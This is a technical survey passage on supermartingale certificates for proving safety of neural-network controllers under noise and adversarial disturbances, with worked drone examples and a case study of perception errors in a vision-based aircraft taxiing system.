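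## Supermartingale certificates for neural controllers

A supermartingale certificate is a function that assigns every state a danger score. Suppose the score is low where the flight starts, is high wherever the drone would crash, and falls on average at every step. The drone can then crash only if the score rises a long way despite its tendency to fall, and a short calculation bounds the probability of that. The calculation needs no transition probabilities between cells, and the bound holds for flights of any length.

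The drone in the previous section would eventually hit the wall in the worst wind, so no certificate can give a useful bound for an unlimited flight. A drone that only has to get back to its planned line is a better example. Let $x$ be its drift towards the wall in metres. The flight starts at $x = 1$, ends safely once $x \le 0$, and ends in a crash if $x \ge 7$. At each step

$$x' = x - 1 + d + w.$$

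The $-1$ is the network's steering, which is constant here to keep the arithmetic short. The adversary picks the wind $d$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and the turbulence $w$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

### Four conditions and a proof

Control theorists and programming language researchers developed such functions separately. In 2004 Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas used them to bound the probability that a random system enters an unsafe region. In 2013 Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan used a related kind to prove that randomised programs terminate. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) combined the two ideas and represented the function as a neural network.

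Their reach-avoid supermartingale proves that a system reaches its goal, without entering an unsafe state first, with probability at least $p$. It is a continuous function $V$ that meets four conditions:

1. $V(x) \ge 0$ in every state.
2. $V(x) \le 1$ in every starting state.
3. $V(x) \ge 1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the expected value of $V$ after one step is at most $V(x) - \varepsilon$. This must hold in every state outside the goal where $V$ is still below $1/(1-p)$.

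To see why they suffice, follow the drone until it reaches the goal or $V$ reaches $1/(1-p)$, and let $T$ be the number of steps this takes. Every step lowers the expected value by at least $\varepsilon$. Since $V$ starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, the average of $T$ is at most $1/\varepsilon$, so with probability 1 the drone doesn't fly on forever. Let $q$ be the probability that $V$ reaches $1/(1-p)$. The expected value at the end is still at most 1, and the other flights can't contribute less than zero to it, so

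$$1 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V(x_T)] \;\ge\; q \cdot \frac{1}{1-p}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q \le 1-p.$$

The drone can crash only if $V$ reaches $1/(1-p)$. By Ville's inequality, which is also the basis of confidence sequences, this happens with probability at most $1-p$. All other flights reach the goal. With $\varepsilon = 0$, $V$ still bounds the crash probability, but the drone might hover forever without reaching the goal.

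For the drifting drone, try $V(x) = 2^{x-1}$. It is 1 at the start and 64 at the wall. The worst wind is $d = 0.5$, which takes the drone to $x + 0.5$ or $x - 1.5$, so the expected next value is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(2^{0.5} + 2^{-1.5}\bigr)\,V(x) \approx 0.884\,V(x).$$

Until the drone is back on its line, $V$ is above 1/2 and therefore falls by at least 0.058 per step on average. All four conditions hold, so the drone crashes with probability at most 1/64. Other functions give different bounds for the same drone.

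| Certificate | Value at the wall | Bound on the crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| $(x + 2.5)/3.5$ | 2.7 | 37% |
| $2^{x-1}$ | 64 | 1.6% |
| $3^{x-1}$ | 729 | 0.14% |
| none (exact worst case) | | 1/1868, about 0.05% |

All three bounds are true, but the first is almost 700 times too high. With a base above about 3.38, the function rises on average in the worst wind, so it doesn't prove a bound.

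### Where the adversary enters

With an adversary, the fourth condition has to hold for every disturbance it may choose, and the average covers only the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[V(f(x, \pi(x), d, w))\bigr] \;\le\; V(x) - \varepsilon \qquad\text{for every permitted } d.$$

Here $f$ gives the next state and $\pi$ is the policy. The proof does not change, because $V$ still falls on average over the turbulence that follows any choice of $d$, even if the adversary uses the whole flight history or chooses $d$ at random. The highest value of the left-hand side over all $d$ is the prevision $F^+$ of $V$, so this condition is a strict form of the invariant rule for loops.

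Averaging over the wind as well can give a badly wrong safety bound. Suppose an engineer models $d$ as uniformly random between −0.5 and 0.5. The function $8^{x-1}$ then meets all four conditions, because its expected value falls by about 40 percent per step. This would put the crash probability below 1 in 262,144, but in a steady wind of 0.5 the drone crashes 140 times as often.

If the adversary sees the turbulence before it picks the wind, the maximum over $d$ moves inside the average, as in the coin-guessing game. A verifier can check this stronger condition by accident. It usually bounds the average by cutting the noise into parts, finding the highest value of $V$ for each part, and weighting these values by the parts' probabilities. If it also lets $d$ range freely within each part, the adversary can pick a different wind for each one, so the resulting bound is sound but can be needlessly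 loose.

All the experiments below treat disturbances as noise with a known distribution, so their guarantees don't cover an adversary. The theory still holds with an adversary, but the fourth condition becomes harder to satisfy and takes more work to check.

### Training a certificate and checking it

Nobody can guess a suitable formula for $V$ for a realistic drone with a neural controller, so Žikelić and colleagues alternate between a learner, which trains a network to serve as $V$, and a verifier, which tries to prove that the network is a valid certificate.

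1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train $V$ on sample states, with a penalty wherever it violates a condition. The output layer can only produce positive numbers, which takes care of the first condition.
3. Cover the state space with a grid. Use bound propagation to check the second and third conditions over whole cells, and check a stricter form of the fourth at the grid points.
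4. If every check succeeds, stop. Otherwise add the failed points to the training samples, refine the grid and go back to step 2.

The stricter form is necessary because the states between grid points have to pass too. If every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point $\tilde x$, the verifier requires

$$\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[V(\text{next state from } \tilde x)\bigr] < V(\tilde x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\,\bigl(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\bigr).$$

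$L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz constants of the certificate $V$, the dynamics and the policy. Moving the current state by $\tau$ changes $V$ at that state by at most $L_V\tau$. It changes $V$ at the next state by at most $L_V L_f (L_\pi+1)\tau$, because the next state depends on both the current state and the policy's action, which also changes. The margin $\tau K$ covers both changes in $V$.

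When the loop ends with a valid certificate, the guarantee holds from every permitted starting state and for unlimited time, under the given dynamics and noise distribution, which must be known in advance. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, objects that such methods either need an accurate explicit model or fully known, differentiable dynamics, or do not scale to large domains. If the dynamics change after deployment, the old proof no longer applies as it stands. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how much of its guarantee engineers can keep.

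If time runs out, the algorithm returns "Unknown", and we can conclude very little about the controller from this. The controller may be unsafe, the certificate network may be too small or badly trained, or the grid may be too coarse. For example, someone who tried only straight-line functions on the drifting drone could never prove a crash probability below about a third, though the drone crashes in fewer than one flight in 1,800. A counterexample from the verifier is only a state where the candidate function breaks a rule, which may be nowhere near a crash, whereas a model checker's counterexample is an adversary that causes the failure in the model.

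Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on three tasks with two state variables each. The policy and the certificate each had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run could take up to three hours. The highest success probabilities they proved were 93.3 percent for a simple linear system, 92.1 percent for balancing a pendulum and 90.4 percent for avoiding obstacles.

In those runs the learner adjusted the policy along with the certificate, so the verified network differed slightly from the original. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started from briefly trained policies. With the policy frozen, the loop failed on all three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it proved 96.7 percent for the linear system and 80.9 percent for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The method therefore worked better for repairing a controller than for verifying an unchanged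 one, at least when the controller was poorly trained.

### Logarithmic certificates

The third condition makes high probabilities hard to certify with this method. For a success probability of 99.9999 percent, $V$ must rise from 1 at the start to a million at the nearest unsafe state. A function this steep has a very large Lipschitz constant, so the verifier needs a very fine grid.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent $\log V$ instead. It then only has to climb from 0 to 13.8. The fourth condition becomes

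$$\log \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[e^{V(\text{next state})}\bigr] \le V(x) - \varepsilon,$$

where $V$ now stands for the logarithm.

For the drifting drone, $2^{x-1}$ has a slope of about 44 near the wall but an expected decrease of only 0.058 near the planned line, so a uniform grid needs more than 5,000 points. The logarithm of this function is a straight line with slope 0.69 and the same decrease everywhere, so about 40 points are enough. Both grids prove the same bound of 1/64. If four axes each needed that many points, the totals would be over 600 trillion for the original function and about 2.6 million for its logarithm.

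Their second improvement is a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constants. Computing a network's exact constant is intractable, so earlier verifiers multiplied together a separate bound for each layer. This amounts to assuming that the input with the largest effect on one layer also has the largest effect on the next. Badings and colleagues instead weight the units by their influence on the output and use the fact that a ReLU is the average of the identity and absolute value functions. On a small example network, this lowers the bound from 10 to 4, which is the true constant. The calculation takes 0.2 seconds, whereas an exact solver usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better bound.

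They also refine the grid only where it might help. If a condition fails at a point by so much that a finer grid could not make it hold, the verifier sends the point straight back to the learner. Otherwise, it splits the cell around the point, using a finer split for larger violations.

The policy and certificate networks in these experiments each had three hidden layers of 128 units, and the experiments ran on a powerful desktop graphics card. The highest probability attempted was 99.9999 percent. The times do not include training the initial policy.

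| Task | State variables | Highest success probability proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 s |
| linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 s |
| pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s |

Without the two improvements, the same program reached 99.9 percent on the easy linear system and 80 percent on the pendulum and on collision avoidance. It proved nothing for the harder layout. The improvements therefore raise the proven probability substantially but do little to extend the method to higher dimensions. In a preliminary test with four state variables, only five of ten runs finished within 90 minutes, with a bound of 99.99 percent.

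The learner could adjust the policy here too. Badings and colleagues also started from policies that four standard reinforcement learning algorithms had trained without regard for verification. Most of these runs ended with a proof, but the results depended on settings that had to differ between tasks. Longer training tended to make verification slightly slower.

### Requirements without an end

A patrol drone must keep returning to its charging station, not just reach it once. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced certificates for all ongoing requirements of this kind, including everything linear temporal logic can express, but only when they hold with probability 1.

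*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extends them to other probabilities. The method pairs the system with an automaton that tracks the requirement, as a model checker does, and then looks for two functions. For the patrol drone, the first would show that it stays within a region forever with probability at least $p$. The second would fall on average while the drone is away from the station, showing that it always comes back if it stays in the region. Together they prove that the drone returns again and again with probability at least $p$.

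Their software represents both functions as polynomials with unknown coefficients and passes the conditions to a solver. The test system is a random walk on a line that starts between 2 and 3, moves by a random amount between −2 and 1, and gets stuck if it passes 100. Proving that it visits the negative numbers infinitely often with probability at least 99 percent took 27 seconds. Other requirements took between 0.35 and 172 seconds. The method can also find a controller, but the controller is a polynomial rather than a neural network. These times are long for a system with one state variable and no neural network, and Henzinger and colleagues report that even the best solvers struggled.

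Their certificates are also incomplete, meaning a controller may satisfy the requirement even if no such certificate exists. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses this problem.

Reinforcement learning may already produce most of what a certificate needs. It usually estimates a value function, the expected sum of future rewards with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Suppose the only reward comes at the goal. Before the goal, the value $U$ of a policy satisfies

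$$U(x) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(x')], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[U(x')] = U(x)/\gamma > U(x).$$

The value rises on average at every step, so a constant minus the value falls on average. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, this difference is a valid certificate for any temporal-logic requirement that the policy satisfies with probability 1, provided that the expected time to the next reward stays bounded. The proof covers continuous spaces, but the experiments use grid worlds small enough to calculate the value function exactly. A neural network only approximates the value function, and even a small error can make the certificate rise somewhere, so a verifier would still have to check every region of the space.

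### Continuous time

A certificate for a drone that moves in steps says nothing about what happens between them, when it might touch the wall and bounce back. In continuous time, the fourth condition concerns the expected rate of change. If the state drifts at speed $f(x)$ and random noise shakes it with strength $g(x)$, this rate is

$$\mathcal{G}V(x) = f(x)\,V'(x) + \tfrac12\,g(x)^2\,V''(x),$$

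and it must be negative outside the goal. The second term is there because noise raises the average of any function that curves upwards.

Suppose the drifting drone moves continuously, with steering of −1 metre per second, wind of up to 0.5 metres per second and noise of strength 1. For $V(x) = e^{\theta(x-1)}$, the expected rate of change of $V$ under the worst wind is $\tfrac12(\theta^2 - \theta)\,V(x)$, which is negative for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1. With $\theta = 0.9$, the crash probability is at most $e^{-5.4}$, or about 0.5 percent.

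Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, were the first to train networks for this purpose with a full proof. Their certificates can also guarantee that the system stays in the goal region after reaching it. The certificate condition involves second derivatives, so the network has to be smooth, which rules out ReLU units. Bounds on second derivatives are loose, so the verifier often had to split cells. They tested the method on two systems with two state variables each, one of them a pendulum with a neural controller. Each verification took 15 to 21 seconds on average, and a run needed 3 to 11 verifications.

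*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a separate verifier. Its program divides the space into cells and computes a guaranteed upper limit on how badly the network violates each condition anywhere in a cell. It then trains the network to reduce the sum of these limits, splitting the worst cells and merging others as it goes. If the sum reaches zero, every condition holds everywhere and the proof is complete. The program can also train a controller at the same time. It works for systems with up to five state variables, the most that any method described here has handled with a full proof, and Kong and colleagues say five is about its practical limit.

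For larger systems, they offer a weaker guarantee, based on random samples, that the conditions hold with high confidence on all but a small part of the space. They demonstrate this on systems with at least ten state variables. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes other work that also replaces the solver with statistics on the training samples.

Such a guarantee does not bound the crash probability, because the proof works only if the conditions hold in every state the system may visit. In high dimensions, a region with a small volume can also be wide. In a ten-dimensional box, a region with a millionth of the volume can be a quarter as wide as the box along every axis. A controller might steer into it, and an adversary would try to make it do so.

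### Joining certificates

A long mission can have a separate certificate for each stage. If the first certificate proves that the drone gets from the launch pad to a corridor with probability at least $p_1$, and the second proves that it gets from anywhere in the corridor to the landing site with probability at least $p_2$, the whole flight succeeds with probability at least $p_1 p_2$. This bound holds even if an adversary remembers the first stage, provided each certificate covers every permitted disturbance. Ten stages each certified at 99.9999 percent give an overall bound of 99.999 percent, while ten at 92.1 percent give only 44 percent, so composition works much better with the high bounds that logarithmic certificates allow.

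*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) applies composition to learned policies. Henzinger and colleagues leave composition of their temporal-logic certificates to future work. Dividing a mission into stages shortens each proof but doesn't reduce the number of state variables. A drone with twelve state variables still needs a twelve-dimensional certificate for every stage, unless some of the variables don't matter in that stage.

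### Are certificates cheap to check?

Checking a certificate for a finite model takes one update per state. Checking a neural certificate at a single state is just as easy, but a proof has to cover infinitely many states. In the experiments of Badings and colleagues, each pass of the verifier took around 20 seconds, and a typical task needed 3 to 10 passes. Someone who receives a finished certificate needs only one pass, which is a modest saving. Even with a known certificate, the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the dimension. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* says such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

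Certificates need much less memory than cell abstractions. On the four-dimensional grid from the previous section, a certificate check doesn't need the 78 trillion numbers that describe the moves between cells, because it visits the cells one at a time and can discard each after checking it. The guarantee also has no time limit, unlike Bacci and Parker's bounds for trained networks.

Cell abstractions are more informative than certificates when the result is disappointing. They can give both lower and upper bounds, and the gap between them shows how much precision the method may have lost. A certificate gives only one bound, for a probability the user chose beforehand. If the loop fails at 99 percent, the user can try 95 percent, but won't know whether the drone fell short of 99 percent or the certificate was inadequate.

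The published results don't show which approach is faster or gives tighter bounds, because they come from different tasks. Bacci and Parker's bound of 0.040 for the car took about three hours to compute, while Badings and colleagues proved far lower failure probabilities within minutes, with larger networks. But Bacci and Parker had to verify a trained network without changing it, whereas the certificate learner could change its policy until the proof succeeded. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same frozen network, with the same noise and time limit.

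## Learned perception, and deciding what counts as chance

Most of the controllers in the last three sections received the state as numbers, such as a position or a fuel level. A real drone often has to estimate its position from camera images, usually with another neural network. Nobody can specify which images are correct for a given position, because the same place looks different in rain, at dusk or through a dirty lens. Verifiers therefore leave out the images and model only the network's mistakes. They then have to decide whether to treat those mistakes as chance or as an adversary's moves. Kwiatkowska and colleagues follow the usual convention and treat sensor noise as chance.

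### Error rates instead of images

Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates.

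1. They divided the distances into five bands and the angles into three (left, straight and right).
2. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true value.
3. They turned the counts into probabilities. For example, the network read 2,139 of 7,035 straight headings as left, so the model makes this mistake with probability 0.304.
4. They added simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and gave the resulting Markov chain to PRISM.

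The network put 62 percent of the distances and 70 percent of the angles in the right band. The table's size depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network, so the method works for networks of any size. PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within 30 steps.

The error rates are only estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the result. This was much harder, and their tool could not get beyond four steps in two hours, even after they removed every misreading that never occurred in the images. Interval MDPs have since reduced the computation needed. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, collected 200 estimates at each of 576 positions of a simulated vehicle and built an interval model with about 16,000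 transitions in two minutes. The model guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.58, while every simulated run in the same environment succeeded.

The taxiing study assumes that the test images are independent draws from the same distribution as the images in operation. The model also draws a new error at every step, so a misreading at one step does not make another more likely at the next.

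### What the independence assumption is worth

Suppose a drone's network misses an obstacle in 1 percent of test images, and the drone hits the obstacle only if the network misses it in three images in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that the network misses the obstacle in three given images is $0.01^3$, or one in a million.

Suppose every miss comes from low sun, which blinds the camera for 100 images at a time and affects 1 percent of all images. In each spell, 98 of the 100 images are followed by at least two more misses. The probability of three misses in a row is therefore 0.98 percent, nearly 10,000 times higher than if misses were independent. A test set of separately taken photographs would show a 1 percent error rate in both cases, but video would also show whether the misses come in runs.

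Confidence intervals do not solve this problem, because they allow for error in the measured average but not for errors that persist from one image to the next. Suppose the interval for the miss rate runs from 0.5 to 2 percent. Even if an adversary can pick a new value from it for every image, the probability of three misses in a row is at most $0.02^3$, or eight in a million. But in low sun, the chance of another miss after the first is close to 1, far outside the interval.

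The taxiing study also tested a run-time check that rejects an image if the network's internal activity resembles a pattern that accompanied large errors in earlier tests. The system then takes another image, and gives up after ten rejections in a row. The check rejected 17.9 percent of the test images. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is $0.179^{10}$, about three in 100 million. But if glare caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine too, so the probability of ten in a row could be as high as 17.9 percent.

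In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the taxiing images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91 percent of the bright images but only 54 percent of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight, the network read 964 bright images correctly and 44 as heading left. In the dark it read 499 correctly and 621 as heading left, so darkness tends to produce the same mistake repeatedly. They then computed the probability of failure within 40 steps for an aircraft that starts on the line and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9.

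| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright throughout | 0.030 |
| drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |
| bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark throughout | 0.551 |

The second row uses error rates calculated from all the images together, as the 2023 study did. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the exact probabilities too seriously, because the model of the aircraft is so coarse.

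### If any image may be misread

The adversarial approach leaves out the error rates and lets an adversary choose the network's estimates. The adversary represents glare, dirt and anything else whose timing nobody can predict.

The published code for the taxiing model is short enough to trace by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight. The adversary makes the network estimate that the aircraft is heading left, so the controller turns right. The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right. The adversary repeats the false estimate, the controller turns right again, and the aircraft exceeds the permitted angle of 35 degrees. The worst-case probability of failure is therefore 1 after two steps.

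A milder version allows only misreadings known to be possible, but still ignores how likely they are. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested an existing shield of this kind and found that it is sound but can be too conservative to be usable.

Another way to weaken the adversary is to limit how often it can cause misreadings. In the taxiing code, an aircraft that turns right by mistake recovers after three correct readings. The first straightens it, the second turns it back towards the line, and the third straightens it on the line. It recovers from a mistaken left turn in the same way. If at least three correct readings follow every misreading, the aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far, however long it drives. Two are not enough, because the adversary can then cause another misreading while the aircraft is angled towards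 the line.

This guarantee needs no probabilities, but TaxiNet does not meet its condition. At the measured rates, it misreads the distance or the angle in 43 percent of images taken when the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight. Even for a much better network, someone would have to show that errors rarely come close together, which again requires evidence about how long they last.

The first two steps are enough to compare the assumptions. With the published error rates, a mistaken right turn has probability 0.27 at the start. Once the aircraft is heading right, a second mistaken right turn has probability 0.037.

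| How misreadings arise | Probability of turning too far within two steps |
|---|---|
| independently, at the measured rates | 1.0% |
| at the measured rates, but possibly with a lasting common cause | 0 to 3.7% |
| at most one misreading | 0 |
| any misreading at any time | 100% |

In the second row, the probability is 3.7 percent if every condition that would cause the second mistake also causes the first, and zero if no condition causes both.

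### Models between chance and an adversary

Watson and colleagues also analyse a mixed model, in which an adversary chooses the lighting for each block of 20 steps and chance decides the misreadings at the rates for that lighting. Their method resembles the invariant rule for loops. It looks for a set of acceptable starting distributions such that an aircraft that gets through a block without failing ends it with a distribution in the same set. If each block fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, then $k$ blocks in any order fail with probability at most

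$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k.$$

For TaxiNet in any mixture of light and dark, they prove this with $\epsilon = 0.306$, which gives a bound of 52 percent for two blocks and 97 percent for ten. If the aircraft drives only in bright light and starts in a good enough position, $\epsilon = 0.01$ is possible, and the bound for ten blocks is below 10 percent. These results support keeping the aircraft off the taxiway in the dark. The model still treats errors within a block as independent, so it doesn't cover errors caused by a raindrop that stays on the lens.

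Conformal prediction avoids this assumption by treating a whole run as a single draw, so errors within a run may depend on one another in any way. For example, the bound can be the largest perception error in 19 recorded runs. If a twentieth run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 runs' largest errors, so it exceeds the bound with probability at most 5 percent.

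*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines such bounds with a worst-case analysis, in which the perception error may take any value within the bound at every step, as if an adversary picked it. The method uses a separate bound for each region of the state space, because cameras often do worse in some places than in others, and divides the permitted 5 percent among the regions.

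One test used blurred images and a neural controller for a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. Geng and colleagues used 500 runs to choose the regions and 1,500 to set the error bounds. With seven regions, the ranges that contain the car's possible states were about a fifth narrower in total than with bounds that depend only on time. In 2,000 fresh runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2 percent of the time. However, analyzing 90 steps took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based bounds.

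The guarantee covers only 95 percent of runs. Covering all but one run in a million would take at least 999,999 recorded runs. The recorded runs must also come from the controller that will be deployed, because a different controller would visit different places and receive different images.

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish this kind of change from a change in the error rates themselves. Rates measured for each state remain valid under a new controller but not under new weather. Their shield uses intervals for these rates and lets the rates vary within the intervals at every step. It computes a set of probability distributions over the true state from the observations so far, and allows only actions that are safe enough under all of them. The provably sound version was too slow for their largest models, and the faster version, based on sampling, lacks the guarantee. *Conformal Safety Shielding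 for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has the network return a set of possible states instead of a single estimate, and treats the choice of set as chance.

### Who supplies the missing probabilities?

Bayesians hold that every unknown should have a prior, a probability distribution expressing what one believes before seeing the data. This works well for error rates. The network placed the aircraft on the right in none of the 398 taxiing images taken far to the left of the line. The 2023 model therefore gives that mistake probability zero, which is too optimistic. A uniform prior over the five bands gives about 0.5 percent, and the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval is 0.75 percent. With more images, these figures would converge, and the choice of prior would soon stop mattering.

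It works much less well for persistence. A Bayesian might give even odds to independent errors and fully shared causes, which puts the probability of turning too far within two steps at 2.3 percent. Separately taken photographs contain no information about how long errors last, so after another million of them the odds would still be even. If the limit were 3 percent, the aircraft would pass only because of the prior. Defenders of imprecise probability would instead report the range from 0 to 3.7 percent, which shows that the data do not settle the question.

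A Bayesian can reply that someone still has to decide whether the aircraft may drive, and that a range alone does not settle that decision. Using the upper end of the range means acting as if the least favourable case were certain. That is a reasonable policy for a safety limit, but the data do not require it.

Practitioners object that an adversary without limits makes every system look unsafe, and the taxiing case supports them. A network that was right 99.99 percent of the time would get the same 100 percent in the table as TaxiNet. An adversary that must respect the measured rates can raise the risk to only 3.7 percent over the two steps, but bounds of this kind also grow with time, as in the 97 percent bound for ten blocks.

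The taxiing data therefore favour treating some of the uncertainty as chance and the rest as adversarial. The images can be used to estimate how often the network errs in a given light, so probabilities with intervals suit those errors. They don't show when the light changes or how long an error lasts, so an adversary should control both until there is enough video to estimate them. This gives a looser bound than a prior would, but better data can tighten it.

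### When the real world is outside the model

A proof gives a bound for every environment in the modelled set. If the real environment is not in that set, the proof gives no bound, not even an approximate one. A stronger adversary doesn't necessarily help, because it can only choose among the moves in the model. In the taxiing model, the aircraft shifts sideways by at most one band per step and never skids. An icy taxiway is outside even the most pessimistic model in the table above, so the table's zero for "at most one misreading" could be wrong on ice.

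Peper and colleagues use a Bayesian test to check whether an existing model fits a new environment. They collect new estimates there, start from a uniform prior over the error rates in each state, and update it with the data. They then compute the probability that the true rates lie within the intervals the model uses for verification. For their simulated vehicle, this probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the original environment and zero in ten altered ones.

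Those ten were easy cases, since the vehicle's success rate had fallen from 100 percent to about 50 percent or less. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes because they could not establish whether those environments fell inside the model, but an operator would most need the test in such borderline cases. They also report the median over all states, so nearly half of the states could fit badly without affecting the result, but their guarantee for a new environment requires the more conservative figure for the worst state.

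This test needs the true positions, which are usually unavailable during operation, so a run-time monitor has to use other signals, such as the rate at which TaxiNet's check rejects images. The scoring method behind confidence sequences also works here. If the monitor tests a rejection rate of 80 percent against the model's 17.9 percent, each rejection multiplies its score by about 4.5. Four rejections at the start of a run raise the score to about 400, which exceeds the 100 needed to rule out the model with 99 percent confidence, so the monitor raises the alarm.

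The alarm means that the model no longer fits, perhaps because the light is worse or errors last longer than assumed. A monitor can also check the sequence of estimates, as in the taxiing model of *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). An aircraft cannot get from the far left to the far right in one step, so if consecutive estimates put it in those two positions, at least one is wrong. But a network that steadily reports a plausible but wrong position can pass both checks. Among the images that TaxiNet's check accepted, the network's heading estimate was right only 76 percent of the time.

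The alarm must also come early enough for the system to respond safely. Two wrong turns are enough to put the aircraft beyond its limit, so a monitor that needs four images is useful only if the aircraft waits while the monitor collects them. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop, but a drone beside an obstacle in gusty wind may have no safe action left when the alarm comes.
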